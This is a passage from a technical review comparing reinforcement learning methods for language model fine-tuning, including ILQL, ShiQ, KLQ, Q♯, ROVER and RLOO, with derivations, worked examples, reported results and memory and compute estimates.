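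In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer a hypothesis for why Q-learning gains little in dialogue. Each partial response has only one history, so the possible texts form a tree, and two logged responses that diverge never reach the same partial text again. Q-learning then can't join the start of one response to the end of another, and a simpler method that asks the model for high-scoring responses should do about as well. The two-token example fits this argument, because fine-tuning only on responses that scored 1 would also teach the model to write "A, D". The argument is weaker when scores are noisy, since filtering then keeps some lucky responses, or when the network can transfer values between similar texts. In their experiments, ILQL was more useful for ranking finished responses than for writing them.

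*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on WebShop with much larger models. With limited data, ILQL scored 0.30 on both Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, while Monte Carlo regression scored 0.24 on Llama and 0.23 on Qwen. With more data, Monte Carlo regression rose to 0.38 on Llama, while ILQL rose only to 0.31. A larger model alone therefore doesn't seem to make backups the better choice.

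Learning a weight for each logged session made at least as much difference. In Verma and colleagues' larger-data setting, it raised ILQL's score from 0.31 to 0.41 and Monte Carlo regression's from 0.38 to 0.43. Part of that gain may come from the validation data used to set the weights, which covered the same product categories as the test data.

Some later work on agents keeps the expectile but applies it to whole steps instead of tokens. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) learns step values this way, then trains the policy by advantage-weighted regression, which was unstable in ILQL's token-level tests. *QLASS* (2025), which also uses Q-values to guide an agent's steps, gives two reasons for learning them offline: the number of possible outputs is unlimited, and random text rarely earns any reward.

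### What the two methods require

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) explicitly makes the common claim that Q-SFT, PPO and GRPO need token-level rewards or reward models and have ratios of propensities in their objectives.

| Requirement | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the logged responses | Yes | Yes, scaled to at most 1 in total |
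| Per-token reward model | No | No |
| Recorded propensities | No | No |
| Importance ratio | No | No |
| Behaviour model while training the values | No | Yes, in the backup |
| Behaviour model when generating text | Yes | Yes |

Mukherjee and colleagues' claim is wrong about reward models, because both methods work with rewards that are zero until the end of a turn or response. The claim is partly right about propensities, since Q-SFT divides by one in every backup. But Q-SFT estimates the propensity by fitting a model to the log, so nobody has to have recorded it. It also uses the ratio to recover a value, not to reweight data from an old policy to a new one.

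ILQL does not need the ratio because Q(s, a) is the expected score once token a has been chosen. How often the behaviour policy chose a affects how accurately the network can learn that expected score, but not the score itself. These frequencies do affect V through the expectile, as in the case of the rare D.

ILQL can sometimes generate well without the behaviour model. Its best visual dialogue result under the yes/no penalty came from simply picking the token with the highest Q-value. The same method scored −6.00 in Wordle, the worst possible result. The cross-entropy weight probably explains the difference. It was 1.0 in visual dialogue and 0.0001 in Wordle, and a large weight trains the Q head to imitate the data as well. Developers should run both models for every token unless they have tested choosing tokens by Q-value alone.

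### Signs that the values are wrong

A Q-value above the highest possible score is a sign that the estimates are inflated. Logging the highest Q-value over the whole vocabulary next to the recorded token's Q-value also helps, because a gap that keeps growing during training suggests that unseen tokens are inflating the estimates. For Q-SFT, the equivalent check is the largest ratio p / μ̂ in each batch.

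A multiplier that is too high produces short, repetitive or empty text while the reward stays high. In the Reddit toxicity test, single-step learning with a multiplier of 32 had a perfect score, zero entropy and no measurable similarity to real comments, which suggests that the model wrote nothing. Developers should therefore choose the multiplier by plotting reward against entropy and reading some samples.

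Results can depend on the expectile, so it helps to train with at least two or three settings, including 0.5. In visual dialogue with the yes/no penalty, expectiles of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave scores of −5.57, −5.64 and −5.89 when the software used Q alone, a modest difference. If a policy's preferred tokens change sharply between settings, its values probably depend on a few rare successes in the log. Generating fresh responses from the points where the tokens change will show whether the model can repeat those successes. If 0.5 does just as well as the higher settings, Monte Carlo regression is a simpler choice.

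## Using the language model's own outputs as token values

Under a KL penalty, the best policy and its token values determine each other. A developer can therefore use the model's logits as Q-values, without adding the extra output heads that ILQL needs. Logits are the scores the model computes for tokens before turning them into probabilities.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose a response needs one more token, and ending it with token a earns a score of Q(s, a). Training chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximise the expected score minus the penalty:

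Σₐ p(a) [ Q(s, a) − β log( p(a) / π_ref(a | s) ) ].

To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by exp(Q/β) and rescale:

p\*(a) = π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_b π_ref(b | s) exp( Q(s, b)/β ).

Solving this for Q and substituting it into the objective leaves

β log Z(s) − β KL(p ‖ p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals p\*. So p\* is the best choice, and it achieves a value of β log Z(s). Calling this value V(s), the optimal policy is

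π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β ).

V(s) can now serve as the score for the token before, and the same argument applies one position earlier. Repeating it back to the prompt gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s·a), where V(s) = β log Σ_b π_ref(b | s) exp( Q(s, b)/β ),

and V is zero once the response has ended. *ShiQ* proves by this backward argument that the solution is unique. Unlike the values that PPO's critic estimates, these assume that the best policy writes the rest of the response, and they subtract the cost of its later drift from the reference.

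The equation is "soft" because V lies between an average and a maximum. When β is very large, V is close to the average of Q under the reference policy. As β approaches zero, V approaches the highest Q among the tokens that the reference policy might generate. ILQL's expectile covers a similar range, but here the penalty determines where V falls within it.

In the two-token example, suppose the starting policy is the reference and β is 0.5. After A, Z is 0.8 × e⁰ + 0.2 × e² = 2.28, so V(A) is 0.5 × log 2.28 = 0.41. After B, Z is e¹ = 2.72. A and B are equally likely at the start, so the best policy writes A with probability 2.28 / (2.28 + 2.72) = 0.46. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the penalty β.

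| β | V(A) | V(B) | Probability of A | Probability of D after A | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The better choice switches from A to B as β rises past about 0.36. Above that value, the drift penalty for making D likely enough to justify A exceeds the gain in score. A policy that favors B under a strong penalty has therefore correctly optimized the penalized objective.

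### Logits and log-ratios

A language model with logits ℓ(s, a) gives each token the probability exp( ℓ(s, a) − v(s) ), where v(s) = log Σ_b exp ℓ(s, b). This has the same form as the optimal policy, and the two match if

ℓ(s, a) = Q(s, a)/β + log π_ref(a | s).

Adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged. Therefore, the probabilities determine the differences between Q-values at that position but not their overall level.

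Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude in *From r to Q* that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some token-level reward. (Their Q also includes the term β log π_ref.) The conclusion holds even for a network with random weights, because one can always derive from the logits a reward for which they are optimal. It becomes useful when training makes that reward match something people want.

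Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

β log( π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s·a) − V(s).

The log-ratio is therefore the token's advantage under the best policy. It also equals the original reward plus a change in the potential V, so using it as a reward preserves the ranking of responses. In the example with β = 0.5, the log-ratios are −0.05 for A, −0.41 for C and +0.59 for D.

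Along a whole response, the log-ratios add up to R(x, y) − V(x). Two responses to the same prompt share V(x), so it cancels when the sums replace the scores in the preference formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ).

DPO trains π to raise the probability of people's stated preferences. If DPO recovers the true preference probabilities for every possible pair of responses, π is the best policy for the reward behind those preferences, and its log-ratios are exact token advantages. This is why some developers use a DPO model's log-ratios as token rewards in PPO.

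The labels compare only whole responses, but they still carry information about tokens. A comparison between "A, D" and "A, C" can affect only the choice between D and C, because A's log-ratio appears in both sums and cancels. Real responses rarely share so much of their opening, so in most comparisons, how the difference between responses is split among tokens depends on how the network generalises.

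Rafailov and colleagues support the token-level reading with examples. In one, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. A 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model gave the altered words low log-ratios and gave the other words similar values in both versions. This is encouraging, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how often the model assigns credit correctly.

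They also tested whether searching for probable text under a DPO model works like searching for high reward. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Over-optimising a flawed reward would produce the same pattern.

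Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. The probability of those responses should then fall during DPO, which can look like a fault. This is expected because the log-ratio β log(π/π_ref), averaged over text from the reference policy, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and cannot rise above it.

### Turning the equation into a loss

*ShiQ* trains a model on scored responses by making its logits satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The simplest loss treats the logits q as Q-values and squares the difference between the two sides at each recorded token:

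( r(s, a) + β log Σ_b π_ref(b | s·a) exp( q(s·a, b)/β ) − q(s, a) )².

The equation must hold at every token, whoever wrote the text, so the loss needs no importance ratio and no recorded propensities. It does need the reference policy's probabilities, which the software can compute by running the frozen model. The guarantee of reaching the best policy assumes that the data cover every response the reference policy could write. No real dataset does, so the values of tokens not tried in the data still depend on how well the model generalises.

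This loss is awkward for language models in three ways, and ShiQ changes the equation once for each.

The first change removes the second model from text generation. With the loss above, the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(q/β), so the software would have to run both models for every token it writes. ShiQ instead trains g = q/β + log π_ref, which turns the equation into

β g(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + β v_g(s·a),

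where v_g is the log of the summed exponentials of g. The ordinary softmax of g is now the best policy, so one model is enough once training ends.

The second change makes the reference logits a sound starting point. If every reward is zero, the reference policy is already optimal, so training should not change it. Without this change, setting g to the reference logits gives an error of β( v_ref(s·a) − v_ref(s) ) at each token, and pre-training does not keep v_ref constant across positions. If v_ref rises from 20 to 25 and β is 0.1, the error is 0.5, as large as many real rewards. Early updates would correct numbers that have no effect on the probabilities, and could damage the policy.

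ShiQ removes this error with potential-based shaping, using −v_ref as the potential:

β( ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a) ) = r(s, a) + β( v_ℓ(s·a) − v_ref(s·a) ).

If ℓ equals ℓ_ref and the reward is zero, both sides are zero. The model now learns only how its logits should differ from the reference logits.

### Why a one-step backup is slow

The third problem is the most serious for long responses. Suppose a 500-token answer scores 1 and the model starts from the reference logits. The target for token 500 contains the score. The target for each earlier token contains no reward, only the change in value of the text that follows it, which is still zero.

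The first update therefore changes only the logit of token 500. This raises the value of the text before token 500, so the second update can change the logit of token 499, and so on. The first token's logit doesn't change until about the 500th update. This count assumes that each logit can change separately, as in a table. A neural network shares weights between positions, but *ShiQ* argues that it behaves similarly.

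Even 500 updates is an optimistic estimate, because the reward signal weakens as it passes back through the tokens. If each update moves a token's estimated value halfway to its target, the first update to carry any reward to the tenth token from the end changes that token's estimate by at most about a thousandth of the reward.

This delay is why, in practice, token-level rewards are needed. A one-step method can learn from a terminal reward in principle, but on a long response, training may end before the reward reaches the first tokens. A reward at every token gives every target some information from the first update. ILQL and Q-SFT both use one-step backups, so they have the same weakness.

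### How multi-step targets remove the delay

Reinforcement learning usually speeds up a backup by adding the rewards from several later steps, with importance ratios if those steps came from a different policy. The KL penalty allows an exact alternative that doesn't need these ratios.

Let δ(s) = β( v_ℓ(s) − v_ref(s) ), the model's estimate of V(s). Since log π is the logit minus v, ShiQ's one-step equation becomes

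δ(s) − δ(s·a) = r(s, a) − β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ).

Adding this up from position t to the end of the response cancels every intermediate δ. With a terminal reward, the result is

δ(sₜ) = R(x, y) − β Σ_{k ≥ t} log( π(yₖ | sₖ) / π_ref(yₖ | sₖ) ).

ShiQ's final loss squares the difference between the two sides at every position and adds up the squares. The score R appears in all 500 terms, so the first token's probability can change on the first update.

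The equation needs no importance ratio because, at the best policy, it holds for each response separately. In the two-token example with β = 0.5, the right-hand side after A equals V(A) whichever token follows: 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 for D, and 0 + 0.41 = 0.41 for C. The log-ratio subtracts the amount by which the recorded token was better or worse than expected, so the right-hand side, unlike an ordinary average of the scores after A, doesn't depend on how often the log contains C or D.

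Developers can also use this to check a trained model. They can take one partial response, collect several completions, and compute the right-hand side for each. If the values vary widely, the model's probabilities are still far from consistent with the scores.

The exact cancellation relies on each token leading to one known next text. *ShiQ* notes that random transitions would bias the loss, so unpredictable replies from a user or tool between turns could bias it too.

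### What ShiQ's experiments found

*ShiQ* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on logged responses and reports the results only as plots. On helpfulness and harmlessness data, ShiQ raised the reward more than DPO did and about as much as Contrastive Policy Gradient, which needs two responses to each prompt. On UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, DPO reached a similar reward to ShiQ but drifted much further from the reference model.

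ShiQ's clearest win was on a benchmark of function calls over several turns, where it could use a separate reward for each turn. It beat multi-turn versions of both other methods, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the test set had only 40 items and the comparison used the best β for each method.

In the ablations, removing the multi-step targets kept the reward from spreading through the response, and the method learned poorly. Removing the shift for the reference logits also made it perform worse than the full version. The researchers didn't ablate the first repair because doing so would have taken too much compute.

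Another variant kept only the equation for the start of the response, giving one squared error per response instead of one per token. It matched ShiQ on the single-turn data and on the function calls. *ShiQ* also proves that this variant has the same best policy when γ = 1. The experiments therefore support multi-step targets but give no evidence that a separate error at every token helps.

### KLQ and its relation to PPO

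KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), the method of Brown and colleagues, applies the same link between policy and values to fresh responses. It keeps a value head V on the policy network and defines

Q(s, a) = β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s).

For each batch, the software computes a target G for every token and holds it fixed. Training then minimises (Q(s, a) − G)², which updates the policy and the value head together, with no separate objective for the policy.

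The target builds on the one-step error

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ),

and adds later errors with the same weights as GAE:

Gₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) + δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ near 1, the final score affects every token in the response at once. Brown and colleagues use λ = 0.95 and find it close to the best setting, although the model sometimes learned faster at the start with higher values.

KLQ's first gradient step raises each token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, as PPO's does. Q includes the log-ratio, so δₜ is the residual that PPO computes when it subtracts a KL penalty at each token, and the gap between G and Q equals PPO's advantage estimate. For the response "A, D", with an accurate value head and λ = 0.95, the gaps are 0.61 and 0.80, the same as in the GAE example.

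The two differ on later updates. KLQ's error shrinks as Q approaches its target, whereas PPO keeps pushing until the clip removes the gradient.

Brown and colleagues prove a broader equivalence for a cautious version of KLQ, whose targets move only a fraction α of the way from the old Q to the new estimate. The proof goes as follows:

1. The Q that minimises the squared error is the average target, (1 − α) × old Q + α × new estimate.
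2. Putting this into the optimal-policy formula gives a new policy proportional to π_old^(1−α) × ( π_ref exp(new estimate / β) )^α.
3. The same policy is the unique maximiser of E[ρ × Adv] − c KL(π ‖ π_old) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where ρ is the importance ratio and c = β(1 − α)/α.
4. A separate squared loss produces the matching state values.

The objective in step 3 is a form of PPO that penalises distance from the old policy instead of clipping the ratio. In this objective, c equals β when α = 0.5 and is four times β when α = 0.2.

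The result shows that fitting token values and maximising ratio-weighted advantages can produce the same policy. Only the second method uses the importance ratio, so the ratio is a feature of PPO's objective and isn't necessary for learning from token-level credit.

The proof does not show that KLQ and standard PPO behave alike. It concerns a KL penalty on distance from the old policy, which runs in the opposite direction from the one in the usual penalty version of PPO. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum for every possible text, while a real run takes a few gradient steps with a network that can't fit everything.

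The largest gap is between the theorem and the experiments. Brown and colleagues set α to 1 in every test, which makes c zero, so the equivalent PPO objective has no penalty on distance from the old policy. With their default β of 0.05, an exact fit to one batch in the two-token example would make D almost certain after A. In practice, the small learning rate and the four passes over each batch probably limit how much the policy changes.

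The tests used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, trained to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference model, although KLQ sometimes lagged on the conversations. Each run took about five hours on four GPUs, and the two methods' times differed by at most two minutes. The settings were originally chosen for PPO, so KLQ may improve with settings chosen for it.

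GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every penalty strength on both tasks. But each comparison used the same 32 prompts per task, so the agreement across penalty strengths is weaker evidence than it would be with different prompts. The results show that, at this scale, a regression on token values can replace PPO's clipped loss without extra compute, but they don't establish whether it produces better text.

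### Steering a frozen model

Another way to use the optimal-policy formula is to leave the language model unchanged and learn only the values. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, start from the fact that appending a token has only one possible result. Repeated substitution then removes the recursion from the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = β log E[ exp( R/β ) ],

where the average runs over completions that the frozen reference model writes after token a. A developer can therefore learn the best policy's values by watching how often the reference model succeeds.

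Each round of training works as follows:

1. The steered model writes a response up to a random point.
2. The frozen model finishes it, and a program scores the answer.
3. A small network learns to predict the distribution of scores from the partial texts after that point.
4. The updated network steers the next round.

The method uses no backup, so the delay never arises. The targets also stay fixed during training, because the frozen model doesn't change. The method needs no propensities, but the frozen model must write the completions, so the method can't simply reuse another model's logged text.

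If scores are 0 or 1 and p is the predicted chance of success, steering multiplies a token's reference probability by 1 + p( e^(1/β) − 1 ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, the multiplier for a token with a 50% chance of success is ten times that for a token with a 5% chance. An earlier method, CD, multiplies by exp(p/β) instead, which raises that ratio to 90. Like single-step learning, CD also steers toward B in the two-token example, however small β is.

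In the main tests, a 1-billion-parameter value network steered much larger Llama models. The table shows the percentage of maths problems solved with one answer per problem.

| Frozen model | Problems | Unsteered | CD | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
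| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 60.6 | not tested | 63.1 |

A 3-billion-parameter value network raised the last figure to 64.1. Q♯ is slightly more accurate than CD and drifts much less from the frozen model. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, its KL divergence from that model was 8.69, compared with 26.8 for CD. These comparisons leave out PPO and GRPO, so they don't show whether steering works better than ordinary training.

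Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with training methods on an artificial path-finding task. The pre-trained model had learned to pick its first step at random, and neither REINFORCE nor a variant of DPO corrected this. Q♯ and CD both reached nearly perfect accuracy. Token values can apparently help when a policy has learned a bad shortcut, at least on a task designed to produce one.

### Valuing a random policy

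He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose using the token values of a policy that picks every token at random with equal probability. If scores are either 0 or 1, a token has a positive value under this policy exactly when some continuation leads to a correct answer. So if a correct answer is reachable from the prompt, always choosing the highest-value token never leads to a dead end.

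The argument fails for graded scores. If three tokens could follow A in the two-token example and only D earned 1, random choice would make A worth 0.33, below B's 0.5, even though A leads to the best response. The values are also impossible to estimate directly for real text, because random choices from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would essentially never produce a correct proof.

The practical method, ROVER, is quite different from the theorem. The previous version of the policy generates a group of responses, and each token receives its response's score minus the group's average. ROVER sets a token's Q-value to ρ log(π / π_old), where ρ is a temperature, and trains it towards that centred score plus the average Q-value over the whole vocabulary at the next position. All the Q-values are zero at the start of each batch, so the first update is an ordinary policy-gradient step, much like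 Dr. GRPO's.

ROVER has no importance ratio in its loss, but it needs the old policy's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the sampled ones. The other methods need only the reference policy's probabilities.

On six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, ROVER averaged 48.4 with Qwen3-8B-Base, against 41.1 for the best baseline, DAPO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its lead over GRPO was smaller, at 36.5 to 35.3. ROVER also preserved more variety in the larger model's outputs. On three maths competitions, the share of problems that model solved at least once in 256 attempts was 16.8 points above the best baseline's. He et al. attribute this to higher entropy during training. The results justify testing ROVER, but they provide little evidence about the theorem, because the algorithm never estimates a random policy's values.

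### Evidence at larger scale

Researchers have tested these methods at a much smaller scale than PPO and GRPO. The largest language model that any of these researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, while Shen and colleagues' comparison of S3AC with GRPO used models of up to 397 billion. Steering a 70-billion-parameter model with Q♯ required training only the small value network.

More recent work in this line mainly uses whole-response losses. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) sums the Bellman errors over a complete response and then squares the total, much like ShiQ's whole-response variant. It needs one response per prompt and no critic.

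*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) describes simple regression losses that drop importance weights and work well in large-scale reasoning training. It attributes their success to a target policy that is more cautious than the usual one. This caution helps when the data are old and a few sampled responses could otherwise dominate an update. The evidence for training without importance ratios therefore extends beyond small models, but it doesn't separate the benefit of token-level values from that of a good regression loss on whole responses.

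## Counting the costs and choosing a simpler method

Memory is usually the first limit on a training run, because several copies of a large model must be loaded at once. Developers also pay for computing time, text generation and human judgments.

### A memory budget for a 7-billion-parameter model

With the common Adam optimiser, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. If every network has 7 billion parameters, each trained network takes about 112 GB and each frozen one 14 GB.

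Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, list PPO's need for up to four networks among its main drawbacks. PPO trains the policy and the critic and keeps the reference policy and the reward model frozen, which takes

2 × 112 + 2 × 14 = 252 GB.

Removing the critic reduces this to 140 GB. The weights and optimiser data then fit on two 80 GB GPUs instead of four, although training also needs room for activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, only the policy has to be in memory, and it takes 112 GB. Adding a critic would then double the memory, which matches the rough estimate in Shen and colleagues' survey.

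ILQL trains a value network and keeps a slowly moving target copy, which together take 126 GB of memory. Single-layer Q heads add about 5 GB for a model that is 4,096 units wide and has a 32,000-token vocabulary. The target copy should use 4 bytes per weight because rounding to 2 bytes would erase most of its tiny updates, and this adds another 14 GB. Developers can train the behaviour model beforehand, but ILQL needs both models in memory to generate text, which takes 28 GB instead of 14.

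ShiQ needs 126 GB of memory to train the policy alongside a frozen reference, and only the policy is needed after training. Because the logged text never changes, a developer could run the reference once, store its outputs and unload it, reducing the memory needed for training to 112 GB.

These figures assume that training updates every weight. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used low-rank adaptation in one experiment to save memory. This method freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With it, all four PPO networks together would take little more than 56 GB, so removing the critic would save about 14 GB instead of 112 GB.

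Methods that sample fresh text also need memory to generate it. A model with 32 layers of width 4,096 stores about 0.5 MB of attention data per token, or 17 GB for one 32,000-token response. Many newer models reduce this several-fold by sharing the data between attention heads.

### Compute, sampling and labels

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about three times as many. PPO needs the equivalent of 11 forward passes per token if it trains on each batch once. Generation, the reward model, the reference model, the old probabilities and the critic's predictions take one each, and training the policy and the critic takes three each. Without the critic, the total is seven. ILQL, ShiQ and DPO need about four per logged token, and ILQL needs another three to train its behaviour model.

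Recomputing the old probabilities takes a lot of compute when responses are long. Zhang and colleagues, whose likelihood gate skips this step, estimate that it takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations for 128 responses of 32,000 tokens each on a 32-billion-parameter model. That is about 17 minutes on one GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. KLQ still needs this step because its targets depend on the policy's probabilities at the start of each batch.

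Sampling fresh responses takes longer than you would estimate from the operation count, because the GPU has to read every weight again for each new token. Reading 14 GB of weights takes about 4 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, so a 32,000-token response takes over two minutes on one GPU. Generating many responses in parallel lets them share each read, but it doesn't make the longest response finish sooner.

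Soft Q-learning needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With 128,000 tokens and 4 bytes per score, a 2,000-token response produces about 1 GB of scores. This adds little extra computation for the trained model, because computing an ordinary log-probability also involves a sum over the vocabulary. The simplest soft Q-learning loss also needs all the reference model's scores. ShiQ's final loss needs only two numbers per token from the reference model, the recorded token's logit and the log of the sum over the vocabulary, which take up 16 KB for the same response.

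Human labels for single tokens would be very expensive. At 2 seconds per token, labelling a 200-token answer would take nearly 7 minutes, and a 2,000-token solution over an hour. The token-level reward methods described earlier avoid human token labels by using a model's edits, attention weights or comparisons between whole responses. They can still require a lot of computation, as SCAR did when it scored single tokens.

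Even comparisons between whole responses are fairly expensive. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out that developers usually pay raters to compare two answers, while ordinary users can give a thumbs up or down to a single answer. They also expect comparisons to get harder as models improve and both answers become good.

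### What each method depends on

In the table, "accepted" means a method can use rewards for particular tokens, and "unusable" means it can use only the total of those rewards. The memory figures use the 7-billion-parameter budget and assume logged responses already have scores.

| Method | Token-level reward | Critic | Propensities | Fresh samples | Networks in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
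| PPO with critic | Accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy, critic, reference, reward model (252 GB) |
| GRPO | Unusable in its standard form | No | Yes | Yes | Policy, reference, reward model (140 GB) |
| ILQL | Accepted | Q and V heads | No | No | Value network, target network (131 GB) |
| ShiQ | Accepted | No | No | No | Policy, reference (126 GB) |
| KLQ | Accepted | Value head on the policy | No | Yes | Policy, reference, reward model (140 GB) |
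| A-LoL | Unusable | Small head on the reference | Estimated | No | Policy, reference (126 GB) |
| RLOO | Unusable | No | No | Yes | Policy, reference, reward model (140 GB) |
| DPO | Unusable | No | No | No, but needs preference pairs | Policy, reference (126 GB) |

None of the eight methods requires a token-level reward. Only PPO and GRPO need true propensities, and they usually train on text from a recent copy of the policy, which can supply them.

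### RLOO and the case for dropping the critic and the clip

RLOO samples k responses to a prompt and compares each response's score with the average of the others:

Advᵢ = Rᵢ − ( sum of the other scores ) / (k − 1).

Suppose the policy in the two-token example generates "A, C", "A, D" and two responses that start with B. The scores are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the advantages are −0.67, +0.67, 0 and 0. Each response's baseline leaves out its own score, so subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the gradient. RLOO uses fresh samples for a single update, so it needs no importance ratio. R normally includes the KL penalty.

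Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue, with models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the dataset's own text.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
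| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

REINFORCE used a running average of past scores as its baseline, so it needed neither a critic nor several samples per prompt, and it still beat PPO. But PPO's Llama dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. The three-point gap between REINFORCE and PPO on summaries is probably a better measure of the critic's effect.

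The study also found that PPO's clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Removing the clip, and then the ratio, did no harm and may have helped slightly. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so the policy changes slowly and large, damaging updates are rare.

This was good evidence for preference training in 2024, but clipping matters more in current reasoning runs. Average answer lengths in the dialogue tests ranged from 16 to 104 tokens across all methods, while reasoning traces often run to thousands, so small changes can accumulate over more tokens. Developers also reuse batches, and without clipping, GRPO became unstable after only two updates per batch.

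Even rare harmful updates caused a collapse in the DPPO experiments, so the low clip rate doesn't prove that the clip is unnecessary, either. The KL penalty may also have helped keep the 2024 runs stable. Zhang and colleagues found that an objective with neither a ratio nor a clip collapsed unless they added a strong enough KL penalty, and many reasoning runs now have no KL penalty.

### Learning from logged scores without ratios

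Contrastive Policy Gradient and Direct Reward Optimisation both train on logged responses without importance ratios. They treat the whole response as one action and use its score minus the KL penalty:

S(y) = R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

At the best policy, S is the same for every response to a given prompt (0.46 in the two-token example with β = 0.5), so it doesn't matter who wrote the responses or how often they wrote each one. The same is true of ShiQ's multi-step equation.

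Contrastive Policy Gradient takes two scored responses to the same prompt and minimises

( S(y₁) − S(y₂) )².

*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) proves that this leads to the best policy if the data cover every response the reference policy could generate. The gradient has the same form as RLOO's with two samples, so the RLOO formula also works on logged pairs, provided the score includes the KL term.

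The baseline matters more with logged data than with fresh samples, where subtracting one doesn't change the average gradient. On logged text, a baseline that is too low pushes up the probability of every logged response, even the bad ones. Flet-Berliac and colleagues showed this on a three-action problem where the worst action was by far the most common in the data. Ordinary policy gradient got steadily worse without a baseline. With the current policy's expected reward as the baseline, it settled on a suboptimal policy, while the contrastive method found the best one.

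Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that this constraint is general. When an update gives each response a single weight and a single advantage, and the data comes from another policy, it can leave the best policy unchanged only if it uses whole-response importance ratios, or if it has a KL penalty and the right baseline. The average of S over the logged responses is one such baseline. The theorem is a good reason not to run RLOO on an old log with the KL penalty switched off, but it doesn't imply that updates that meet neither condition will fail on nearly fresh data, where the error is small.

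Flet-Berliac and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on logged pairs of summaries. Their method reached a higher reward than DPO and IPO, a related preference method. The same reward model supplied the training scores and the final evaluation, so the result shows better optimisation but not necessarily better summaries. When β was too low, the reward fell, and this did not show in the validation loss. Developers therefore need to generate and score some text during training, even with a purely offline method.

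*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted the contrastive method because it accepts any kind of score and uses less memory than PPO. Tang, Cohen and colleagues use the same consistency between responses in AGRO, the method they present in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. AGRO beat their baselines on maths problems with both fresh and logged data.

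Direct Reward Optimisation needs only one scored response per prompt. With no second response to compare, it trains a value network to predict S from the prompt, and minimises

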